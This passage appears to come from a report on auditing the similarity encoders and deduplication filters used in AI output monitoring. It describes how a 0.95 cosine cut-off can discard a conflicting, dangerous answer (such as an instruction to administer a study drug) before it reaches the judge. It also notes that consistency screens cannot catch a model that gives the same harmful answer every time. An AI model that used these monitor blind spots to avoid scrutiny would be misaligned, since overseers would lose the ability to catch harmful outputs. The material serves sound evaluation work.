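Developers should test their choice of encoder separately. They can write pairs that share most of their words but call for different actions, and pairs that call for the same action in different words. Frias recommends this audit before any cosine threshold is used, and warns against testing only on examples written by the team that built the system. Frias also fitted a correction for word overlap on the controlled pairs and applied it to the monitoring tool's two sets of rewritten instructions. The correction scored 0.750 on the first set and 0.533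 on the second, which was written separately.

Removing near-duplicate answers before sending the rest to a judge leaves fewer to evaluate, but it can also remove answers that conflict with the others. A common software filter uses a cosine cut-off of 0.95, and in Frias's tests it dropped the conflicting document 20% to 90% of the time, depending on the encoder and task. With the same cut-off, a program would treat the instructions to withhold and to administer the study drug as duplicates, and might remove the dangerous one before it reaches the judge.

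A reviewer can estimate how often the screen misses conflicting decisions by checking a random sample of the prompts that pass it. If the reviewer checks 300 such prompts and finds none with conflicting decisions among its answers, the true rate among passing prompts is below 1%, with 95% confidence. The reviewer should also check whether the shared decision is acceptable, because the procedure cannot otherwise detect a model that gives the same harmful answer every time.
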